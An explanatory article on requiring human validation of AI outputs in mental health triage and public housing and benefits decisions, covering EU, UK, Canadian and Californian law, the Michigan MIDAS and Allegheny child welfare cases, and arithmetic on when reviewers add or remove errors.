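# Human override requirements for high-stakes AI decisions in mental health and public resource allocation

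## What a human override requirement is and why it is proposed

A human override requirement is a rule for decisions that can seriously affect a person, such as who gets mental health care, a welfare benefit or a home. Under the rule, an AI system's output in a high-stakes case takes effect only after a human reviewer, such as a clinician, caseworker or benefits officer, has validated it. To validate an output, the reviewer examines the case individually and then approves, changes or rejects the output. A reviewer who decides differently from what the system recommended has overridden it.

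An early version of the human override requirement appears in The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, released at an international conference of data protection commissioners in 2018. One line gives everyone the right to "a final determination made by a person". Legislatures, agencies and researchers have since written the rule in different forms, while the systems it would govern have spread. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) describe algorithmic systems in public benefits that do everything from data entry to determining eligibility and allocating care. AI use at the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the country's largest public health insurance programmes, rose 78 percent between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026).

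### Two cases from input to outcome

Two invented cases show where the rule applies. In one, a family doctor refers a 29-year-old man with depression to a public therapy service. An AI system reads the doctor's letter and the man's online questionnaire, predicts that he is unlikely to get worse in the next three months, and recommends the routine list, which has a fourteen-week wait. His partner moved out last week. He told the receptionist by phone, but the questionnaire has no field for it.

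In the other, a mother of two asks a city housing office for help. The office has nine subsidised flats this month and offers them to families who score above 60 out of 100 for risk of homelessness. The system gives her family 48, partly because it treats their present address as stable, although they are living in her sister's living room and the landlord wants them out by Friday.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate four stages that people tend to treat as one: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. These stages apply to the two cases as follows.

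| Stage | Therapy referral | Housing help |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Low chance of getting worse | 48 out of 100 |
| Recommendation | Routine list | No offer this month |
| Decision | A clinician settles which list he joins | A housing officer settles whether the family gets an offer |
| Execution | The service books a date in fourteen weeks | The office offers the last flat to someone else |

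The system produces a recommendation. The decision begins when someone with authority takes up that recommendation, and under the rule it becomes final, meaning staff may act on it, once the reviewer has validated it. Without the rule, software could move the man to the routine list overnight without anyone at the service deciding to. The distinction between recommendation and decision can also disappear when a person is nominally in charge. In its *SCHUFA* ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Darapaneni and colleagues read the case as treating the score as the decision because the lender simply adopted it.

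### Validation before, appeal after

An appeal is a review that the affected person requests after the outcome has taken effect. Unlike in validation, that person has to start the review and bears any harm in the meantime. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Most people cannot count on that. The man on the routine list may never learn that a system ranked him, and a person in a depressive episode would find it hard to contest a waiting time.

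Appeals also reach a skewed set of cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to low grades that their children in fact earned. If flawed human reviewers give way, the appeals add errors. Validation covers people who would never have complained, and it happens while a human can still step in before the output takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, regards this as the most consequential moment for oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Sometimes there is too little time to step in. In its explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice concedes that nobody can insert a human decision before a self-driving car acts, and asks in that case for a human assessment when the system fails. Therapy triage and housing allocation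 usually leave time for a human decision beforehand.

### In, on and over the loop

Human involvement is usually described in terms of a loop, but the terminology is muddled, partly because it comes from aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recounts. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer way to distinguish the arrangements, based on what happens if the human does nothing. A human in the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect, so if the clinician never signs, the man never joins any list. When the human is on the loop, the lists update at midnight unless the clinician, watching a screen, stops them. Older scales of automation place these two arrangements side by side, as approval and veto, although inaction has opposite effects in them.

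A human over the loop sets the goals and reviews totals. In the housing office, this would be the manager who picked the threshold of 60 and reads a monthly report on who received flats. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a weakness in each position. Approving every case is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high, monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades, and reviewing totals reveals harm to an individual late.

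A human override requirement puts a reviewer in the loop, but the reviewer's presence alone is not enough. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a checkpoint provides no oversight if people pass it as a matter of routine. The reviewer's powers also matter. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses computability theory to distinguish a human who can only let a process run or halt it from one who makes a single real choice at the end and one who works back and forth with the machine throughout. A housing officer whose screen offers only "proceed" and "stop" has the weakest of these roles. She can block a decision to refuse a family housing, but she cannot put the family forward for a flat, so the arrangement does not meet the requirement.

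### Four reasons, and what greater accuracy does to them

Current AI models can do much of the assessment work in both cases. They can read a referral letter, check a file against eligibility criteria, notice a contradiction and draft a reasoned recommendation. The dispute over the rule is therefore no longer only about capability, and a fair way to test each reason for the rule is to ask whether it would hold if the system were more accurate than the reviewer. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play, including slowing things down and preserving jobs. The case for validation rests mainly on four reasons.

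One reason to require human override is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and garnish their wages with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of those accusations wrong, against 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. Almost any review helps when a system is this inaccurate, though the comparison was not an experiment and 44 percent is still a very high error rate.

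With a good system the arithmetic turns. Let *a* be the share of the system's outputs that are correct, *c* the correction rate (the share of its wrong outputs that reviewers put right) and *f* the false override rate (the share of its correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change). After review, the share of correct outcomes is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and review improves on the system alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *af*. Suppose the system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and reviewers put right 60 percent of its 50 errors, a gain of 30. If they also spoil 2 percent of the correct outputs, they lose 19 and come out ahead. At 4 percent they lose 38 and leave matters worse than they found them. A reviewer who would do worse than the system working alone can still add accuracy, then, provided the overrides fall mostly on the system's mistakes. At 95 percent accuracy the reviewer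 must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one; at 99 percent, more than 99 times. The model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) points the same way: when the AI is the more accurate party, people do better by taking more of its advice.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong, makes it harder for human reviewers to catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, including those for medical diagnostics. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), reported more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better system may therefore make fewer errors but also make reviewers less likely to catch them. Of the four reasons for requiring human override,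 catching errors is the one that progress in AI weakens most.

**Using facts the system never received.** A reviewer with better information can correct the system without having better judgement. Crootof and colleagues imagine a tool that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions knows that the estimate does not apply. The phone call to the receptionist and the sister's living room are facts of the same sort, and without them a system could be wrong about this family even if it assessed everything on the form accurately.

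This reason for human override still holds as systems become more accurate, but only while the reviewer has information the system lacks. An office could record the missing fact and run the system again, so the argument supports having someone talk to applicants more than having someone sign off on decisions. Binns (2022) argues more strongly, in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, that only human judgement can meaningfully assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. There is some evidence that combining human judgement with an algorithm works in practice. In a randomised trial in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that workers integrated an algorithm's predictions effectively into their decisions. The workers had an advantage of their own and knew what information the algorithm used, which matters because reviewers need to know that to tell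 what information it lacked.

One reason to require human override is that it gives the person affected by a decision someone who must explain it. Reasons help people decide whether to accept a refusal or how to contest it. Crootof and colleagues wrote in 2023 that algorithmic systems often failed to give satisfying reasons. Current models write fluent ones, but these may not match what actually produced the score. Explanations from a reviewer who merely approved the score have the same problem. However, a housing officer owes the applicant an answer and can face consequences for giving a bad one, which is not true of a model.

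Huq doubts that this amounts to a general right, because officials make many serious decisions, from street stops to a court's refusal to hear a case, without giving reasons. Huq also does not accept that a human decision is more dignified, since an official who ranks an applicant in a few minutes may humiliate her more than a machine would. That describes an overloaded benefits office well, so this reason for an override depends on reviewers having time to listen.

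Others base the case for a human role on the position of the person judging. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that whoever judges should be someone who could stand in the judged person's place. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this would hold even if machines were better in every utilitarian sense, because role-reversibility makes mercy possible. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. The argument fits the criminal jury, whose members come from the same public that stands trial, but it applies only loosely to a salaried clinician sorting referrals.

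**Keeping responsibility with an identifiable person.** This reason applies however accurate the system is, because even an excellent one will fail someone, and that person needs an official or clinician who answers for it. But holding a reviewer responsible is fair only if they had, in Crootof and colleagues' terms, the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame while the people who built and bought the system escape it. A city could also make one senior official answerable for the whole housing system without requiring case-by-case validation, so this reason supports the rule but does not make it necessary.

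Huq concludes that people should have a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a right to a human one, but excludes decisions that call for moral judgement. The housing case includes such a judgement. Estimating how likely a family is to become homeless is a prediction, but deciding whether that family should come before a disabled man who is likely to stay housed but in misery depends on what the city owes to whom. Schneier on Security's *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* makes the same distinction, expecting AI to outperform people on fact-based tasks and people to keep the judgements where values conflict. Some of those judgements can be written into the scoring rules in advance, and the case for human validation of individual decisions is strongest where they cannot.

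### The main objections

The most obvious drawback is delay. A review queue holds up approvals as well as refusals, and the man with depression would go without treatment while he waited. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Cary Coglianese points out that some human-run systems already make people wait years for a decision, and he suspects that many of those people would prefer a machine. Review also costs money and takes staff time. In a therapy service, the reviewers may be clinicians who would otherwise be seeing patients.

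France's data protection authority warns that human intervention can make outcomes worse, whether people accept the system's suggestions blindly or reject them on principle (CNIL, 2024). Reviewers also bring their own prejudices, which Coglianese considers harder to remove than a statistical bias that engineers can, in principle, correct. Solove and Matsumi (2024), who want humans to decide, hold that decisions about people involve moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, but they also acknowledge that humans often perform badly when reviewing algorithmic output.

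The last objection is that a human override requirement can give false reassurance. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the green claims of polluting companies, because it makes a system look safe without showing what the human does. If reviewers accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat that system as fully automated. An agency could otherwise adopt a system that it could not have defended without a human's sign-off. The objection is sound against any office that cannot show how often its reviewers change an output and how often they are right to do so.

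## Deciding which decisions need a human

An office that adopts a human override requirement has to say which outputs wait for a reviewer. If too many do, reviewers spend the day approving appointment reminders and have little attention left for a family staying in a relative's living room. That family's case never reaches them if the requirement is too narrow. Lawmakers in Europe and North America have already faced the questions of what counts as a decision, what makes one high-stakes, whether approvals need review as well as refusals, and what to do about a score that staff almost always follow.

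### What counts as a decision

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read the word broadly in its SCHUFA ruling, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

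In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK regulator, the ICO, treats a decision as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. This excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set. For example, a shop decides which payment cards to accept, and its till only carries out that decision. A lettings platform does make a decision when it weighs someone's letting history, landlord ratings and behaviour before blocking a lease. The housing office's refusal is also the system's decision because, although a manager chose the cut-off of 60, the family's score of 48 came from an evaluation of their circumstances.

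Excluding fixed rules from an override requirement makes sense as long as the facts are certain. Many benefits have an income ceiling, for example, and comparing an applicant's income with it takes no judgement. But if a language model reads the applicant's payslips and mistakes a yearly bonus for a monthly wage, the model's error can cause a wrongful refusal even though a human wrote the ceiling. An override requirement should therefore treat any fact that an AI system has inferred as part of that system's output.

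Some claims also fail without anyone refusing them. For example, an office asks for another document, the applicant misses the letter, and the software closes the file after thirty days. It helps to ask what happens if nobody does anything further, the same question that separates a human in the loop from one on the loop. The output is a decision, whatever the office calls it, if the person then loses something or goes without something they asked for.

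### What makes a decision high-stakes

Under UK law, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one. Granting or refusing a benefit or housing support has a legal effect. To judge whether other effects are similarly significant, the ICO suggests looking at how the decision affects a person's finances, work, health, education, housing and access to essential services, among other things. A video service's recommendations would usually not be significant. A decision that hardly matters to most people can be significant for someone at risk, such as a child.

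The same output may be trivial for one person and ruinous for another, which makes it difficult for an organisation with thousands of cases to decide who needs the safeguards. The ICO advises applying them to everyone unless the organisation can confidently identify the people who will be seriously affected. A therapy service cannot do this confidently, because it has given the system the task of identifying those patients. All of its list placements therefore count as high-stakes, including those of patients who would have been fine.

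The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in advance, in Annex III. These include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. They also include systems that prioritise emergency calls or triage emergency patients. With a list, an agency doesn't have to argue about significance case by case, but some cases remain doubtful. The housing score fits the entry on benefits and services. The therapy system is harder to place, because nobody disputes that the man is eligible, the system decides only how long he waits, and a routine referral is not an emergency.

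A system on the list is not automatically subject to a human override requirement. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding, overriding or reversing an output. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. Having a human on the loop could satisfy these duties even if that person does not validate individual cases.

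Some listed systems can also avoid high-risk status. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists the exemptions, which cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a human has already finished, the detection of patterns in past decisions, and tasks that prepare for an assessment, such as translating a referral letter. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 require a narrow reading of all four. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling in EU law means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, behaviour or economic situation. Scoring someone's risk of homelessness is profiling, so the housing office could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks.

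A summary of the referral letter is harder to classify. It looks like preparation because it need not evaluate anyone, but if the clinician reads only the summary and it leaves out a sentence about suicidal thoughts, the omission may decide which list the patient joins. Whether a task is preparatory depends on what the reviewer still looks at afterwards. Providers who rely on an exemption must document their reasoning and register the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplifies these duties but keeps them.

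That regulation also postpones the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A city that buys a housing score in 2027 might use it for almost three years before the AI Act's oversight duties apply, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

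Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment that places each system on one of four levels, based on how severe its effects are, how long they last and whether they can be undone. A system may decide alone at levels one and two, but a human must make the final decision at levels three and four, where effects are hard or impossible to reverse. The directive binds only federal departments, and provinces run most health care and social housing, so it is more useful as a model than as law for the two invented cases.

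Canada is right to give reversibility the weight it does, because reversibility determines whether an appeal could replace validation. An office can repay a few pounds wrongly cut from a benefit, but it cannot give the family a flat that someone else has moved into or undo the man's fourteen weeks of untreated depression. Under a workable significance test, a decision would therefore need validation if a wrong outcome could seriously harm the person's health, home, income or access to an essential service, and a correction some weeks later would come too late to undo the harm. If the harm would be serious but fully reparable, a fast appeal may be enough, as long as the person can realistically use it and can manage without the money until it is decided.

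### When the law lets a system decide alone

The CJEU treats Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle", so an organisation can breach it even if no affected person complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under each exception, the person can still obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result. Because these are rights to an appeal, Article 22 requires human involvement before the outcome only where no exception applies. A government that wants to automate housing allocation can legislate to create an exception.

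Article 22 is under negotiation, after the Commission proposed changes to it in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would shift the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but clarifies that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This clarification would matter more to banks than to benefits offices. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text still had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article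 22 had not been amended as of that report, on 22 October.

The UK has gone further in allowing automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell the person, let them make representations, offer human intervention and allow them to contest the outcome. If the housing office were British and its score used only addresses, incomes and family size, it could refuse the mother automatically and involve a person only if she objected.

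The old caution survives for special category data, a legal class that includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. When a significant decision rests even partly on such data, a system may make it alone only under one of three conditions, which the ICO sets out:

- the person has explicitly consented
- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, and a substantial public interest condition applies
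- the law requires or authorises the decision, and a substantial public interest condition applies.

Mental health decisions almost always fall under this stricter rule, because it is hard to sort people by psychological need without using their health information. The man's depression questionnaire consists entirely of health data. He has no contract with the public therapy service, and his consent would be doubtful if refusing it meant losing his place in the queue, since consent has to be freely given. Unless a law authorises the automated placement, the service needs meaningful human involvement, the test in UK law that separates a human decision from a solely automated one. Under the ICO's draft guidance, meaningful involvement requires, among other things, a person with authority to change the outcome before it applies.

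A housing office can come under the stricter rule without noticing if its score adds points for a disability or a psychiatric diagnosis, because the decision then rests partly on health data. An automatic refusal would be unlawful unless one of the conditions applies, even if the same refusal would be lawful for a family whose score used no health data. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make social security decisions for which an official is responsible, so a disability benefit decision could qualify as authorised by law. Ministers can also specify in regulations under Article 22D what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects are significant.

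### Refusals only, or approvals too

European law covers favourable and unfavourable decisions alike, at least on the ICO's reading, because approving a benefit has a legal effect just as refusing it does. An old US rule also covers both approvals and refusals. Federal law requires states to use staff employed under merit-system standards, meaning civil servants hired for their qualifications rather than through patronage, to certify people for the food assistance programme SNAP. The rule was meant to address who employs the decision maker, and it does little to ensure that the civil servant carefully reviews what the software has prepared.

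California chose a narrower design for health insurance. Its law SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent clinician must make every determination of medical necessity, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Read literally, that requirement includes approvals. But the express ban covers only adverse decisions, and on the narrower reading an insurer's software may still approve care without a clinician.

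Reviewing only the adverse recommendations can take much less time than reviewing all of them. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, its software recommends approving 850 and refusing or cutting back the other 150, and a clinician needs twelve minutes for each review. Reviewing only the 150 adverse recommendations would take 30 hours instead of the 200 needed to review all 1,000.

Having humans review only recommended refusals and cuts has two further advantages. Approvals go through at once, so review does not delay help for the people the system would approve. Every override also favours the patient, so a careless reviewer may miss a wrongful refusal but cannot take away treatment that the system was about to grant. Canada's immigration department has used a similar arrangement for some visitor visas, in which software can find a straightforward applicant eligible but only an officer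 can refuse.

The drawback is that nobody reviews the approvals. If 4 percent of the 850 are wrong, 34 mistakes go unnoticed. That may be tolerable in California's setting, because a clinician has already examined the patient and requested the treatment, so an automatic approval still rests on human judgement. The patient may still receive unnecessary treatment, which other members pay for through their premiums. Where no professional made the request, an automatic approval may involve no human judgement.

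Reviewing only the low scores works much worse when resources are scarce. If a housing office has nine flats, each offer to one family is also a refusal to another. If the system wrongly gives one family a score of 75 and an officer reviews only the low scores, she may decide that a mother who scored 48 should have a flat and find that none is left. Therapy places are similar, because an unneeded urgent appointment delays someone else's. When approvals draw on a fixed supply, reviewers have to see them alongside the refusals before anyone offers the flats or appointments.

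Adverse-only review also misses people for whom the system never makes a recommendation. SB 1120 applies when a provider requests care, but if a doctor does not recognise a patient's depression, there is no request for an insurer to deny. The same gap appears when a health service uses a model to search patient records for people at risk of suicide and calls those the model flags. An at-risk patient the model does not flag receives no refusal for anyone to review. Extending validation to approvals would not help, since reviewers would still see only flagged patients. The service would have to separately review a sample of patients the model did not flag.

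### When the score is the decision

All of these laws rely on an organisation being able to tell a human decision from an automated one. A court case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency, tested whether that is possible. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

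The CJEU rejected that division of labour. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that a score with such a determining role is itself an automated decision, even though another company sends the refusal. If scoring were only a preparatory act, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

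Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observes that the SCHUFA ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank and as evidence at another. SCHUFA also involved two organisations, and a housing office that runs its own model could argue that the ruling does not apply to it for that reason. But the finding about dependence does not seem to require a second organisation, and a family is no better off when the officer who defers to the model works for the office that runs it.

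Staff can agree with a score at a high rate because the score is good or because nobody is checking it. It would therefore be misleading to apply the ruling by treating a score as the decision once staff follow it in, say, 95 percent of cases. In the earlier example, the system made 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer would change those 50 outputs and leave no errors. The reviewer who corrected 30 errors and spoiled 19 correct outputs changed 49 and left 39 errors. Both reviewers follow the system about 95 percent of the time.

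Outcomes for people with low scores are more telling, because the finding in SCHUFA concerned refusals. An office can check, in cases where the system recommended against the applicant, whether the officer had any information besides the score, whether she used it, and whether it ever changed the outcome. If a score of 48 leads to a refusal whatever else is in the file, the office should treat the score as the decision. It then has to have a person judge the case before the refusal, or show that the law permits a refusal without human judgement.

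### A procedure applied to six decisions

The four choices can be put as questions, to be answered for each type of output before the system goes live.

1. Will the output settle what happens to the person if nobody does anything further, or do staff follow it almost regardless of the file? If neither, no validation is needed.
2. Could a wrong outcome cause serious harm that a later correction would not undo? If not, rely on appeals and spot checks.
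3. Is the outcome adverse, or does granting it use up something that another person needs? If neither, let it take effect and check a sample.
4. Can the case safely wait for a reviewer? If it can, hold it. If not, choose another interim rule, which means granting the help provisionally, or acting at once and reviewing afterwards.

A legal check comes on top, since a statute may demand a human where these questions do not.

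| Output | Where the questions lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Housing score of 48, no offer | Settles the outcome, hard to undo, adverse | Validate before releasing any of the nine flats |
| Depressed patient to the routine list | Settles the wait, hard to undo, adverse | Validate, and keep his place in the queue meanwhile |
| Emergency call ranked as non-urgent | Serious and adverse, but cannot wait | Act at once, with a dispatcher reviewing within minutes |
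| Disability payment renewed at the same rate | Favourable, and nobody else loses | Renew, and check a sample |
| Wording of an appointment reminder | No serious harm likely | No validation |
| Patient not flagged as a suicide risk | No output to validate | Examine a sample of unflagged patients |

The disability payment shows why the legal check is separate from the four questions. Under those questions, the AI system could renew the payment without human approval, and making a disabled person wait for a signature would do more harm than good. In the UK, however, automatic renewal would have a legal effect and use health data, so the agency would first have to identify the law that authorises it and the public interest condition that applies.

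The answers can also change while the software stays the same. If an appointment reminder starts cancelling the appointment when the patient doesn't reply, the software is deciding more than how a message is worded. The emergency ranking could wait for a dispatcher's approval on a quiet night but not during a heatwave. Offices therefore need to ask the questions again whenever they change what an output triggers.

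## How often reviewers catch errors and how often they add them

Holding an output for review is worthwhile only if reviewers correct more outputs than they make wrong. Michigan's unemployment fraud findings, mentioned earlier for their 93 percent error rate, look like strong evidence that reviewers do correct more. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer program to identify fraud and set penalties. The program decided some cases alone and staff were involved in others. The agency later re-examined both groups.

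Published figures for the case conflict because the agency reported in stages. Michigan Public's *State review* reported the 93 percent figure in December 2016, when the agency had re-examined only some of the automated findings. By May 2017 the agency had also reviewed 14,454 findings that involved staff and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency published the final totals that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the program made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. Neither total includes another 4,955 cases that had gone through appeals.

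The 44 percent should therefore be compared with 85 percent, not 93. Even that gap does not measure the investigators' contribution, because cases were not assigned to the two groups at random. The program started every case and referred some for further review, and the referred cases may have been stronger or weaker from the outset. The totals also cover only people who received a penalty. If an investigator dropped an accusation after reviewing it, there was no penalty to re-examine, so the figures omit the investigators' successes.

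If the program was wrong in 85 of every 100 cases in both groups, and investigators never dropped a genuine fraud case, they would have had to drop about 73 of the 85 false accusations to bring the error rate among the remaining cases down to 44 percent. But if the referred cases were more often correct to begin with, investigators may have dropped hardly any, and the published totals are consistent with either explanation.

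Investigators also had little chance of catching many of the errors. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's May figures, 72 percent of the reversals concerned findings based on averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly across it, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden earnings. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. An investigator who applied the agency's method correctly would have confirmed these findings. Only 15 percent of the reversals came from new information the agency got by contacting the claimant. Reviewers can notice when a system departs from the office's rules, but they will usually repeat mistakes in the rules.

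### The accuracy test

The Michigan totals do not include the correction rate *c* or the false override rate *f*, which are both needed to tell whether review helped. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, review reduces errors only if *p* × *c* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*.

If an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 5 percent are wrong, there are 500 errors. Reviewers who read all 10,000 files and correct 40 percent of the errors fix 200. If they also wrongly change 2 percent of the 9,500 correct decisions, they add 190 new errors. In total, they change 390 decisions and reduce the number of errors by ten, from 500 to 490.

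The table keeps the correction rate at 40 percent and varies the other two numbers. The last column gives the false override rate at which review stops helping.

| Share of outputs wrong before review | Errors without review | Errors if *f* = 1% | Errors if *f* = 2% | Errors if *f* = 4% | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,280 | 1,360 | 1,520 | 10% |
| 5% | 500 | 395 | 490 | 680 | 2.1% |
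| 1% | 100 | 159 | 258 | 456 | 0.4% |

Reviewers who would improve on a less accurate system make results worse in every column when the system is right 99 percent of the time. To break even, they would have to leave 996 of every 1,000 correct outputs unchanged. A useful review step can therefore become harmful when an office buys a better model, even if its staff work the same way as before.

When a decision has only two possible outcomes, the test is whether more than half of the overrides are right. In the worked example, 200 of the 390 overrides (51 percent) are right. An office can check this by having someone decide a sample of the overridden cases afresh, and it doesn't need to know its system's error rate to do so. The sample would not measure the errors that reviewers let through.

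The test gives every error the same weight, but some errors often do more harm than others. If reviewers see only recommended refusals, a correction gives help to someone who should have had it, and a false override gives help to someone who did not qualify. If a correction matters five times as much as a false override, then in the bottom row of the table, at a false override rate of 2 percent, the 40 corrections are worth 200 points against 198 for the added errors, so review does slightly more good than harm. This weighting does not apply to the nine flats, where the two kinds of error do similar harm.

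A failed correction can also use up a case's only review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a review of US food benefits in which AI flags likely payment errors, 80 percent of the flags are real, and staff try to correct them. In one version, staff also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Under this version, 25 jurisdictions still reached the target when the AI detected fewer errors, and 24 did when staff corrected fewer of the flagged errors. Failed corrections did more harm than missed flags because a flagged case gets no further review, whereas an ordinary review may still catch an error the AI missed. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but in many real offices a reviewer's signature also closes the file.

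A reviewer's *c* and *f* can also change. A manager who tells staff to be more sceptical of the system will probably raise both. A reviewer helps by distinguishing the system's mistakes from its correct outputs, and reviewers in different jobs have differed widely in that ability.

### Child welfare screeners and bail judges

Some of the best field evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began showing workers on its child welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, calculated from government records on the people involved. The workers decide whether the county investigates. If the score for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home reached 18, the screen labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. The fault fed wrong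 inputs, often zeros, into some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the corrected scores with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals.

Workers investigated 66 percent of the calls that carried the mandatory label, but 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the rest. Social workers' findings from visits to the families support these choices. The county later provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

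These rates cannot be used directly in the accuracy test because the score covered only risk. A worker could rightly decline a high-scoring call if, for example, the county had recently investigated the same family. Still, workers followed more than half of the labels that were shown by mistake, although they were better than chance at spotting them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the information workers had. They heard the call itself and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the score had used a false zero. They had also learned to screen calls before the score existed, so they knew how to read that history without it. It is uncertain whether people who joined later would do as well. The error was also well suited to human review because the correct facts were on file. If a model has all the right facts but weighs them badly,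 reviewers can't find the error by checking the records.

Earlier experiments with risk scores gave less encouraging results. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise research, including Green and Chen (2019), in which people who saw a machine's predictions could improve on their own judgement but still did worse than the predictions alone. Participants also used the predictions in ways that widened racial disparities.

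Bail judges do even worse on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large US city who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases, detaining 12 percent of the defendants it recommended for release and releasing 54 percent of those it recommended for detention.

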